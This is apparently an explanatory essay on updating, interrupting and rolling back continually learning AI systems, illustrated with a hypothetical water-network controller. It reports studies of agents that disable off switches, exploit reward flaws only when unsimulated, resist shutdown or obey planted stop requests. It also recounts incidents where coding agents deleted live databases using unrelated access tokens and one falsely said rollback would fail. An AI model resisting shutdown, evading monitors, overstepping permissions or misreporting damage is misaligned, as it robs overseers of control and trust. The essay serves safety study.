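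A system that learns from every observation may have no distinct version to test. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) points out that in fast systems such as advertising auctions and trading, the question changes from when to retrain to how much to learn from each observation.

Designers can avoid this by separating learning from release. In *SoftModel* (Xie, 2026), a working copy learns continuously while a committed version stays in use. The working copy replaces the committed version only if it scores higher on recent data it wasn't trained on. The water controller's working copy could learn every four hours and go into service once a month. The utility would also need old test cases from droughts and storms, since recent data might contain neither.

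### Updating without losing safety

Testing can stop bad updates from going live, but it doesn't improve the training that produces them. Researchers working on continual safety alignment try to make training itself less damaging, so that a model keeps its safe behaviour as it learns new tasks. For language models, this usually means still refusing harmful requests.

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides continual-learning methods into three families. Replay trains the model again on old examples, which developers must store. Regularisation limits changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. Methods in the third family put new learning into separate modules, which makes the system larger.

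Three studies from 2026 applied related ideas to language models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The rows below compare each method with ordinary training. The studies used different tests, so the results can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method and model | Measure | Ordinary training | With the method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect safety-related directions (Llama 2) | Safety score, higher is better | 43.6 | 85.2 | About 1 point on the new tasks |
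| Leave out disruptive examples (Qwen2.5) | Harmful requests that succeed | 36.7% | 10.2% | 51% more computation |
| Replay refusals (Mistral) | Harmful requests that succeed | 69.6% | 1.0% | Many refusals of harmless requests |
| Match the original model's outputs (Mistral) | Harmful requests that succeed | 69.6% | 46.7% | Keeps the original model's faults |

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes the first method, which was tested on a model trained on medicine, law and programming in turn. Without the method, the model's safety score, which combines refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias, fell from 91.4 to 78.3, 61.5 and then 43.6. The method identifies the directions of weight change that most affect safe behaviour and removes most of each update's movement in those directions. After each subject, it tests the model on 200 harmful requests and runs repair training if refusals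 have fallen more than 5% below the original rate. Slow drift remains a concern, because even with the method the score dropped by about 2 points per subject, to 81.6, when the researchers added two more subjects.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, change the training data instead. They measure how much each example would change the model's weights and train only on those with a moderate effect. The examples with the largest effect are often questions with very short answers, because the model has learned to answer at length. The method needs no special safety data, and on Llama 3.1 it cut the success rate of harmful requests from 44.2% to 18.3%. With a regularisation method, the rate was 17.4% on Qwen2.5 but 40.2% on Llama 3.1, so a utility couldn't assume that a method proven on one model would protect another. Merely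 capping how much each example could change the weights barely helped, with a rate of 31.2% on Qwen2.5.

The last two rows come from *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026). Before any new training, Mistral complied with 52.1% of harmful requests and refused 13.0% of harmless requests that merely looked suspicious. Replaying examples of good refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but raised refusals of harmless requests to 66.4%. Training the model to match its original outputs raised those refusals only to 18.1% but left most of the harmful compliance in place. Combining the two methods resulted in 7.1% harmful compliance and 60.5% refusal of harmless requests.

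Guo and colleagues simply mixed 10% safety data into each subject's training and had less success, with a final safety score of 64.8. But their score also covers truthfulness and bias, which examples of refusals may not address, and they used different models and data.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's methods all scored nearly the same on the new tasks, so a gate that tested only those tasks would have missed both kinds of harm. After ordinary training on the same three tasks, Llama 3 complied with anywhere from 19.6% to 52.1% of harmful requests, depending on the order of the tasks. A gate should therefore run after every stage of training, and its tests should include harmful requests and harmless ones that look suspicious.

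### What a gate cannot see

Testing an update before release protects only the behavior that the tests measure. Hamm and Zhang point out that an update can remove one of several safeguards against the same failure without changing any test score. Suppose the controller checks both a flow meter and a tank gauge before it opens a valve. If an update makes it ignore the gauge, the tests may show no difference until the meter breaks. Under the hair-trigger theorem, even perfect results for today's version can't guarantee the next one, so every update needs its own test.

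Extra tests, like extra reviewing models, add little if they share the same errors. In another of Ma and Wu's experiments, a program searched for actions that worked well in an inaccurate learned simulator. The chosen actions' success rate was about 41 percentage points lower in the true environment than in the simulator, and drawing new cases from the same simulator didn't reduce the gap.

The world can also change after the test. If the utility connects a new housing estate, the test results no longer describe the network that the controller runs. Ma and Wu exclude such changes from their guarantee.

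Finally, an agent's memory can change between gates while its weights stay the same. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents in a simulated household after every 20 steps of learning from harmless tasks. Harmful requests soon succeeded more often, and no agent returned to its original level of safety. In tests of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline.

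When a working system's behavior changes, the cause can be hard to identify. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) notes that an email agent may behave differently over time because the emails have changed, even if its memory has had no effect. To isolate the effect of memory, testers can give the same cases to an agent with its current memory and to a copy without it. The utility could run this test each time the controller has stored a set number of new notes, such as 20. At 200 notes a day, that would add ten daily tests to the six for weight updates.

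## Stopping a system that learns from being stopped

If a bad version of the controller still gets through the gate, the operators have to stop it. A fixed controller behaves the same way after a restart, but one that keeps learning also learns from the stop. If stops lower its score, training favours whatever makes them rarer. That could mean pumping more carefully, but it could also mean keeping the pressure just below the level at which an operator would step in, or neglecting the districts that operators watch most closely.

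### A robot at a doorway

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for fetching a box from outside, so it should fetch boxes. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it back in. A trip outside then earns only 0.5 points on average, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, although nobody intended that.

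Suppose the person always stops the robot at the doorway. Whether it learns to avoid the doorway depends on its learning method. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in situation s. After each action, they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the robot actually takes next

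Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ discounts later rewards. Setting γ to 1 keeps the numbers simple.

At the doorway, going on is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0. Q-learning values the trip to the doorway by the better option, so its estimate is 1 however often someone makes the robot wait. Sarsa averages over what actually happens next, so its estimate is 0.5 when people stop the robot on half its trips. Staying inside is worth 0.6, so a robot trained with Sarsa stays inside, as it would whenever people stopped it on more than 40% of trips.

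Suppose the robot could disable its stop button for a penalty of 0.1 points. Under Sarsa, this would raise the value of a trip from 0.5 to 0.9. Under Q-learning, it would lower the value from 1 to 0.9, so training would not favour it.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to choose the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Q-learning meets this definition. Sarsa does not, but it does with a small change that makes its update use the action its own policy would have chosen next instead of the one a person forced on it.

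The result also depends on how the system records a stop. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as temporarily replacing the robot's policy, so the recorded action is waiting. If the recorded action were going on, with no reward, Q-learning would also value going on at 0.5 and avoid the doorway. The utility's engineers could easily make this mistake by logging the command the controller issued instead of the one the pumps carried out.

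Deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data is also likely to introduce a bias, as Orseau and Armstrong warn. If operators mostly step in when the controller is doing badly, the remaining data make it look better than it was.

### Assumptions that fail in practice

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and a robot that tries every action in every situation infinitely often. A water network doesn't fit these assumptions, because its sensor readings combine in endless ways and no pump command can return it to its earlier state after a main bursts. The proof also describes only what happens in the limit, so it doesn't show how a system will behave after a year of use.

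The proof relies on endless exploration, so it requires that a stop sometimes fail. If stops always worked, the robot might never learn what lies beyond the doorway. The chance of failure must shrink towards zero, and in one of the paper's schedules it is c/log t after t steps, where c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1, about one stop in 14 would still fail after a million steps, which the water controller would reach in 23 days. A smaller c makes stops more reliable but slows exploration. The utility would do better to let the controller explore in a simulator and install a stop that always works on the real network.

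Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly to raise the total reward, can be made safely interruptible. This matters for current AI agents because developers often train language models with such methods. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that a method that simply maximises total reward takes interruptions into account. They also compared four learners in small simulated worlds. In one world, a supervisor could stop the agent unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Q-learning and a modified form of Sarsa did not disable the off switch. Ordinary Sarsa did, as did an evolution strategy, which tries variations of a policy and builds on those that score best.

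In another environment, the agent could exploit a flaw in its reward. The supervisor first ran the agent's policy in a simulation and, if the policy exploited the flaw, stopped the agent in reality. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy produced agents that exploited the flaw in reality but not in the simulation. Q-learning agents exploited it in both, so the supervisor kept catching them. They scored worse, but they made the flaw obvious to the people in charge.

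The learners that ignored interruptions also ignored damage to themselves. In a third test environment, the agent could drink whisky, which earned a small reward but made its later movements erratic. Q-learning drank it, while ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided it. A water controller that ignores damage in this way might keep relying on a valve that sticks. Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by recording a stop as a forced action and a sticking valve as a property of the water network, but they have to classify each kind of interference correctly.

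### Treating a stop as information

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is correct and that stops are unrelated to it. These assumptions fit a stop for maintenance, but operators may also stop the controller because it is pursuing the wrong goal. A learner that ignores such a stop misses important evidence that its goal is wrong.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this second case. A robot aims to maximise what a person values but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

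Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a person who always decides correctly, the person blocks the action whenever it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the action could turn out good or bad.

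People make mistakes, however. If the person errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

This falls to 4 when e is 1/3. With a less reliable person, the robot scores higher by acting without asking. Sometimes it should act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

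The acceptable error rate falls quickly as the robot becomes more certain that the action is good:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect person | Error rate at which the incentive to defer disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A system that learns continually tends to become more certain. The water controller could therefore have a strong incentive to defer to its operators in its first month and almost none after a year, even if they were as good as ever. Designers could keep it artificially uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes a robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

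Blocking good actions and letting bad ones through also affect the robot's incentive to defer differently. Under the general formula in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017), deferring in the example is worth 8(1 − f) − 4m, where f is the probability that the person blocks a good action and m is the probability that they let a bad one through. If the person approves everything, deferring is worth 4, the same as acting alone. So inattention by itself doesn't give the robot an incentive to bypass people, but needless stops do. If the person caught only 13.6% of bad actions, like the testers who reviewed planted commands, the incentive to defer would disappear once they blocked more than 6.8% of good ones.

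### Objections and extensions

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that even rare misunderstandings can remove an AI system's incentive to check with its user before acting. In the paper's example, a hotel booking is worth between −10 and 90 to a user, with every value equally likely. An assistant that books at once gets 40 on average, and one that first asks a perfectly reliable user gets 40.5. If the user's answer is misleading with probability ε, the average for asking falls to 40.5 − 41ε, which is lower than 40 once the error rate exceeds about 1.2%. Bad audio, lies and self-deception could easily cause that many errors.

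Neth's deeper objection is that the model may replace one hard problem with another. Designers make a robot uncertain about what people want because they can't write it down exactly. But once people can send misleading signals, whether the robot defers depends on its initial beliefs about their preferences, and those may be just as hard to get right. The robot could also listen to a person's answer and then ignore it, so an incentive to learn from people is not necessarily an incentive to obey them.

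*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises an objection from Milli and colleagues, who argue that a robot that acts on an imperfect person's underlying preferences can serve that person better than one that follows every instruction. That may well be true on average. But operators most need to stop the controller when it has misjudged those preferences, and then its estimate of them is a poor guide to when it should obey.

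The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows, which is unrealistic for a controller with 5,000 sensors. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and show that a robot with private information may do best by not always asking, even when the person is perfectly rational. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the deletion code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

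| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should approve only on the new system, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The second arrangement is better for the user, but the user can no longer block the old code.

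Garber and colleagues prove that giving people more information sometimes makes the robot defer less. A little communication between the two can have the same effect. But if the robot can pass on everything it has observed, it can leave every decision to the person without any loss. For the water network, this would mean a summary containing everything relevant to the decision, which is hard to fit on a screen that operators have to read in seconds.

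Garber and colleagues cite a proof by Freedman and Gleave that the main results of the off-switch game also depend on there being no penalty for asking. In the example with a perfect person, a 4-point penalty for delay would cancel the benefit of deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot can learn about people's preferences in other ways, it may have an incentive to disable the switch, gather that information, and then decide for itself.

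Other researchers have looked for agents that don't depend on such a calculation. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that agents that meet some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even to their own detriment. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that this argument leaves out the effect of a request to stop. An agent that gives weight to human preferences may prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop.

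One proposed remedy is to train an agent to be neutral between running for a short time and running for a long time. Researchers have tried this in small grid worlds. Thorstad objects that it makes the agent much less useful. If a short run achieves 1 unit of work and a long run achieves 100, an ordinary agent chooses the long run, while a neutral one chooses each half the time and averages 50.5 units. A neutral water controller might also do nothing to prevent its own breakdown.

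### A stop that doesn't need cooperation

Some language models have interfered with shutdown in tests since 2025, as *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports. However, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes the behaviour to unclear instructions rather than self-preservation. In newer tests of seven models that could verify a stop request, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found overall non-compliance rates of 0.8% to 3.6%, depending on the setting.

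Whatever the cause, a stop that fails even 1% of the time is too unreliable for a water network. The stop should work without relying on the controller, by cutting its connection to the pumps. This requires separate hardware with its own cable, which the controller must have no permission to change. The trading pause in the Flash Crash also didn't rely on the trading programs, because the exchange imposed it on all of them.

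A controller can't disable an external stop, but it can still learn to avoid being stopped. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a filter on its actions. The utility could check for avoidance at the update gate by running each new version through the same simulated cases twice, once with the operators able to stop it and once without. If the version's choices differ between the two runs before anyone has intervened, it has learned to take the stop into account.

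Orseau and Armstrong don't intend an agent to stop for just anyone, so they have its designers specify what counts as a stop command, such as a digitally signed message. Verification matters because when Biyani and colleagues tested models without it, those that most reliably obeyed genuine requests also tended to obey fake ones planted in the data they read. A physical switch in a locked control room can't be used by unauthorized people or triggered by planted requests. Each water operator should be able to use it alone, because waiting for a colleague takes time. Restarting the controller can require two people, since it is rarely as urgent.

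**Copies and subagents.** Suppose the controller has started 20 subagents to plan repairs and order chemicals. If a stop command has an independent 99% chance of reaching each one, it has only an 82% chance of reaching all 20. Staff may also not know about every subagent. It is safer to cut off something all the subagents need. For example, every command could pass through one gateway that requires a permit, and the permit could expire after 10 seconds unless a separate device renews it. When an operator presses the switch, the device stops renewing the permit. The controller can then issue at most five more commands at its normal pace, and after 10 seconds no subagent can act, including any that staff didn't know about. However, a fault in the device would also stop the controller.

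The operators must also cancel commands already waiting at the pumps and turn off any software that automatically restarts crashed programs. They should pause the learning too, because otherwise a working copy could train on the record of the stop while the operators are looking for the cause.

### Why an abrupt stop can be dangerous

Cutting off the controller doesn't by itself make the network safe. If an emergency stop slams a valve shut at the end of a long pipe, the moving water piles up against it and sends a pressure wave back along the pipe. Engineers call this water hammer, and its size follows from a textbook formula:

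pressure rise = density of water × speed of the wave × change in the water's speed

If a valve suddenly stops water moving at 2 metres a second, and the pressure wave travels at 1,000 metres a second, the pressure rises by 20 bar, several times the normal pressure in a water main. In a pipe 3 kilometres long, the wave takes 6 seconds to travel to the far end and back, and a valve that closes faster than that produces the full surge. Slowing the water steadily over 30 seconds limits the surge to about 20 × 6/30 = 4 bar. So part of the delay before a stop takes effect may be there to protect the pipes.

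A stop can also interrupt a sequence of commands. If the controller is switching a district from one reservoir to another and has closed the old supply but not yet opened the new one, freezing everything leaves the district without water. Designers can mark such commands as a group, so that a stop first completes or reverses the whole group. Other equipment may need to stop at the same moment. A disinfectant pump that keeps running after the water stops would build up a dangerous dose in the pipe.

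Whoever takes over may also have to deal with a fault that the controller was masking, as the crew of the Boeing 747 did when its autopilot gave out. A display that shows how much correction the controller is applying to hold the pressure steady would give the operators some warning.

### What runs after the stop

In Orseau and Armstrong's framework, an interrupted robot follows a separate interruption policy, such as stepping away from a cliff edge. The water network's equivalent is its fixed pumping schedule. This fallback should not learn, so that earlier tests still apply, and it should not use the sensor that caused the trouble.

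The utility also needs to know how long the fallback can last. If the schedule supplies 200 cubic metres an hour less than customers use, and the tanks hold 4,800 cubic metres in reserve, the operators have 24 hours to find the fault. In a heatwave, with a shortfall of 600 cubic metres an hour, they have 8 hours. That time can shrink as the region comes to rely on the controller's efficiency.

Operators can sometimes avoid a full stop by first pausing the controller's learning, tightening its limits, or removing one district from its control. These steps are less disruptive, so operators may be quicker to use them when they are unsure. But they help only if the operators have some idea where the fault is. Knight Capital's staff lost much of their 45 minutes to partial repairs, so the utility should set a time limit after which operators must switch to the fallback, even if they haven't found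 the cause.

Planned stops need different treatment, because a learner that ignores interruptions won't prepare for them. If maintenance takes the controller offline at 2 a.m. every night, the controller should fill the tanks beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong leave open how to design an agent that prepares for a scheduled interruption without resisting it. The utility could have ordinary scheduling software raise the target tank levels at midnight, so the controller would fill the tanks without having to learn about the stop.

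Regular drills would show whether the switch, the fallback and the operators all work. Each drill also interrupts the controller, so the log has to record it as a forced action. Otherwise, the controller may learn from the drills to avoid being stopped.

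## Undoing what the system has done

After the operators stop the controller, they may have to restore the model, its stored data and the water network. Suppose a faulty version ran for six hours. It drained two tanks, added too much disinfectant to the water, ordered a lorryload of chemicals and saved 50 notes to its memory. Loading the previous checkpoint restores the old weights within minutes, but it doesn't delete the notes, refill the tanks, remove the excess disinfectant or cancel the order.

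Rollback means returning a model or its surroundings to an earlier saved state. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents with lasting memory, found some form of it in only 27 of 435 works. The 27 works include those that revert a stored fact, compensate for a half-finished task, or undo an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Undoing outside effects is the rarest of the three, although repairing the system's internal state cannot replace it.

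Conditions may also have changed since the checkpoint was saved. If engineers replaced a pump during the six hours, the restored version has no information about the new one. It also has no record of the chemical order, so it may place the order again. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) describes ACRFence, a system that addresses this problem by recording irreversible effects and restricting what a restored agent may retry.

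The old version may also repeat the original mistake, because the rollback removes what the system learned from it along with the bad weights. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) lets an agent return to an earlier state with a note about what went wrong. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and environment together, and keeps information from earlier attempts. Such a note helps only if the diagnosis is right. A note to pump harder whenever district 7 reads low would bring back the water controller's fault.

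### Degrees of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have saved the whole earlier state, whoever is acting must be able to write it back without another person's help, and the change must not have been seen or acted on by anyone outside. Deleting a public post fails the last condition, because people may already have read it.

Their scale has five classes, starting with actions that change nothing. The other four also make sense outside software:

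| Class | Software | Finance | Water network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restorable | Editing a private file that has a saved copy | Changing a draft order | Changing a target that the controller hasn't used yet |
| Reversible at a known cost | Creating a database table, which may leave a trace after deletion | Buying shares that the firm can sell again for a small loss | Emptying a tank that spare pumps can refill overnight |
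| Hard to recover | Deleting data that only the hosting company can restore | Making trades that only the exchange can cancel | Bursting a main |
| Irreversible | Publishing private emails | Revealing a secret bid to a rival | Supplying overdosed water that people drink |

Waghmare and Sufi put all changes to physical states in the hard-to-recover class. That would be too broad for a water network, where nearly every command moves water.

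They also gave draft labels to 536 tools that agents can use. About 62% of the tools change nothing. Of the 203 that do change something, 115 are labelled irreversible. These figures count each tool once, so they don't measure how often agents take irreversible actions.

Undoing an action can destroy work that came after it. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by editing a text file, sometimes adding a later edit by someone else, and then trying to remove the first edit in three ways:

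| Later edit | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | File restored | File restored | File restored |
| In another paragraph | Later work lost | Left for a person | First edit removed, later work kept |
| On the same line | Later work lost | Left for a person | Left for a person |

Each result was the same in all four versions of the file, which differed only in their characters and line endings. The experiment shows how each method can fail, but not how often it would fail in real use.

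In a similar case, deleting a newly created table from a database also erased a row that someone had since added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had at the start, so a test that only compared the starting and final states would have counted this as a perfect recovery. In the water network, restoring yesterday's valve settings could reopen a pipe that a repair crew has just shut.

### Measuring lost options

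Labels require someone to judge each action in advance. Another approach is to estimate how much an action would rule out, and subtract a penalty from the agent's reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define one such penalty:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every state x in S, the set of all possible states. The current state is s, and s′ is a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can reach x from s. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can reach x and 0 if it can't.

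Suppose a valve can be open or shut and a pipe can be intact or burst, which makes four states. While the pipe is intact, the controller can reach all four. After a burst, which the controller can't repair, it can no longer reach two of them, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. Shutting the valve adds no penalty, because the controller can open it again.

An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline. It gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so an agent that had broken one had no reason to spare the rest. Relative reachability reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. In a network of many pipes, each burst halves the number of reachable states, so the first burst adds 0.5 to the penalty and the tenth adds less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value most.

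The choice of baseline can also create strange incentives. In one small simulated world, a conveyor belt carried sushi towards a customer. Agents that used the starting state as their baseline took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer eating it, which would be irreversible. In another simulated world, agents earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it reached the end and broke. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, so that it broke as it would have without them.

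Comparing each action with doing nothing for just that step avoids both problems, but only if doing nothing is a sensible standard. On a winding road, a car will crash if its driver does nothing, so the measure wouldn't penalise an agent for spilling coffee in the car. The exact calculation is also impossible for large systems, because it compares every pair of states. Even if each of the water network's 5,000 sensors had only two possible readings, there would be 2^5000 states.

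Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the agent's ability to achieve various goals instead of its ability to reach states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of extra goals. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still expect after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

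Suppose the extra goals are to keep the north tank full and to keep the south tank full, and each has a value of 10 if the controller does nothing. Draining the north tank lowers the first value to 4. The penalty is 6, or 0.3 of the total of 20. With λ at 0.67, the paper's default, the controller loses about 0.2 points for draining the tank, so draining is worthwhile only if it earns at least that much more than doing nothing.

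The extra goals can be random, and five were enough in the small grid worlds that Turner and colleagues tested, probably because many goals depend on the same things. The penalty also applies when an action makes the agent better at achieving the extra goals, which discourages it from disabling its off switch. A version that planned several steps ahead passed all five of the paper's tests, while relative reachability passed three.

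A version that looked only one step ahead failed the off-switch test. Suppose an extra goal earns 1 point for every step the agent stays on, with each later point worth 0.4% less than the one before. Someone will shut the agent down after two steps unless it disables the switch. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250 points. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling it is therefore only 1 point, although the difference between staying on and shutting down is about 250. Looking further ahead fixes this but requires an accurate model of what will happen.

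Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), later tested the method in more complex simulated worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted it to language-model agents by using scores from other models and adjusting λ to keep the average rate of bad outcomes near a target. A target average can still allow some bad outcomes, which is a serious limitation when a single one is permanent.

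### Making actions easier to undo

*GoEX* (2024), an early design for running language-model agents, proposed that people check an agent's actions afterwards and reverse the bad ones, with limits on the damage the agent could do. Engineers can make this possible in several ways.

A snapshot saves the whole state of a system so that staff can return to it. It works well for files and databases, as long as nobody has added anything since and the agent can't delete the snapshot. Waghmare and Sufi simulated this with recordings of agents at work. Of 59 cases in which an agent added text to a file, only 15, about a quarter, met their conditions for a private saved copy. The simulation restored all 15 files exactly.

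When a snapshot can't help, a compensating transaction may offset the original action, as a refund offsets a payment. SagaLLM, which Waghmare and Sufi also describe, applies this idea to plans that several agents carry out. If the water controller has booked a lorry and paid a deposit, and the chemicals then turn out to be out of stock, the system would reclaim the deposit and then cancel the lorry, though a cancellation fee might remain. Some effects can't really be compensated for. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that after an agent has sent an email, the best remaining option may be a follow-up.

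Staged execution lets people see the expected changes before they take effect. A delay before commitment goes further by leaving time to cancel after someone has given the order. Suppose staff take 12 hours on average to notice a wrong deletion, with the same chance of noticing in every hour. The chance that they notice within T hours is:

1 − e^(−T/12)

A one-hour delay would catch 8% of wrong deletions, and a 48-hour delay would catch 98%. The utility could delay deletions and chemical orders, but not a valve command that has to relieve pressure immediately.

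Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do in the first place. For example, an agent that plans repairs needs permission to read pump records but not to delete them.

### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent told Lemkin that rollback wouldn't work, but he tried it anyway and got the data back, according to his posts, reproduced by LatestLY.

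An agent that has just caused damage is an unreliable source on whether people can repair the damage. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on agents whose reports conceal failures. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, warns that a rollback also discards later edits and database changes. If the agent's false report had led Lemkin to spend a week rebuilding the records by hand before trying the rollback, the rollback could have erased that work. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback and starting work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

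In April 2026, an agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test system when its login details didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also delete live data. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups that Crane could see.

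PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy of its database. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane helped the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Customers who had joined in the past three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment service was still billing them.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether the hosting company, Railway, could recover the rest. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes once its chief executive was in touch with Crane. Most of the delay came from finding out that a usable copy existed and reaching someone who could restore it.

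Railway gives its account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company kept separate backups at another site, but the deletion had made them look unavailable. Its website already gave people 48 hours to cancel a deletion, but the older interface that the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the delay to that interface. Crane complained that every token gave full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

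A similar accident in February 2026 shows that recovery can depend on outsiders. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code when a setup mistake on a new laptop led the tool to erase a live course website, according to Fortune (2026). Grigorev's account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, records that support staff at Amazon's cloud service found a snapshot at about 12:30 a.m. and that the database was back at about 10 p.m. While waiting, Grigorev turned on deletion protection and set up more backups.

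### Reviewing only what people can't undo

The water utility could require approval only for commands that can't be undone. If these make up 1% of the controller's commands, 18 an hour would wait for an operator. The three operators can together review 45 an hour, so their load would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and the average wait from 4.3 minutes to about 19 seconds. They would also need time to reverse mistakes among the other commands. If one in 1,000 of those went wrong and took 10 minutes to reverse, the load would rise to about 0.5.

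This depends on classifying commands correctly. If the software recognised 95% of the irreversible commands, about 22 a day would still go out without review. If it also wrongly held 1% of the reversible ones, the load would return to nearly 0.8.

Classification is hard even for ordinary software. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft labels, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe. Some differences arose because the rules were unclear, for example about whether an automatic notification counts as telling outsiders. Sufi is a co-author, so the review was not independent.

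An action's class can depend on the circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi found that reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and that text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. The utility can easily refill an emptied tank in a wet spring but may be unable to in a drought. It should therefore treat unfamiliar commands as irreversible, and classify the others by the network's current state as well as the type of command.

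Many small reversible steps can also add up to serious harm. Suppose each of the controller's commands releases 2 cubic metres from a reserve of 4,800, and spare pumps can put back 100 an hour. Operators could reverse one command in just over a minute. But at 30 commands a minute, the controller would empty the reserve in 80 minutes, and refilling it would take 48 hours. A limit on the total amount released would prevent this without requiring approval for each command.

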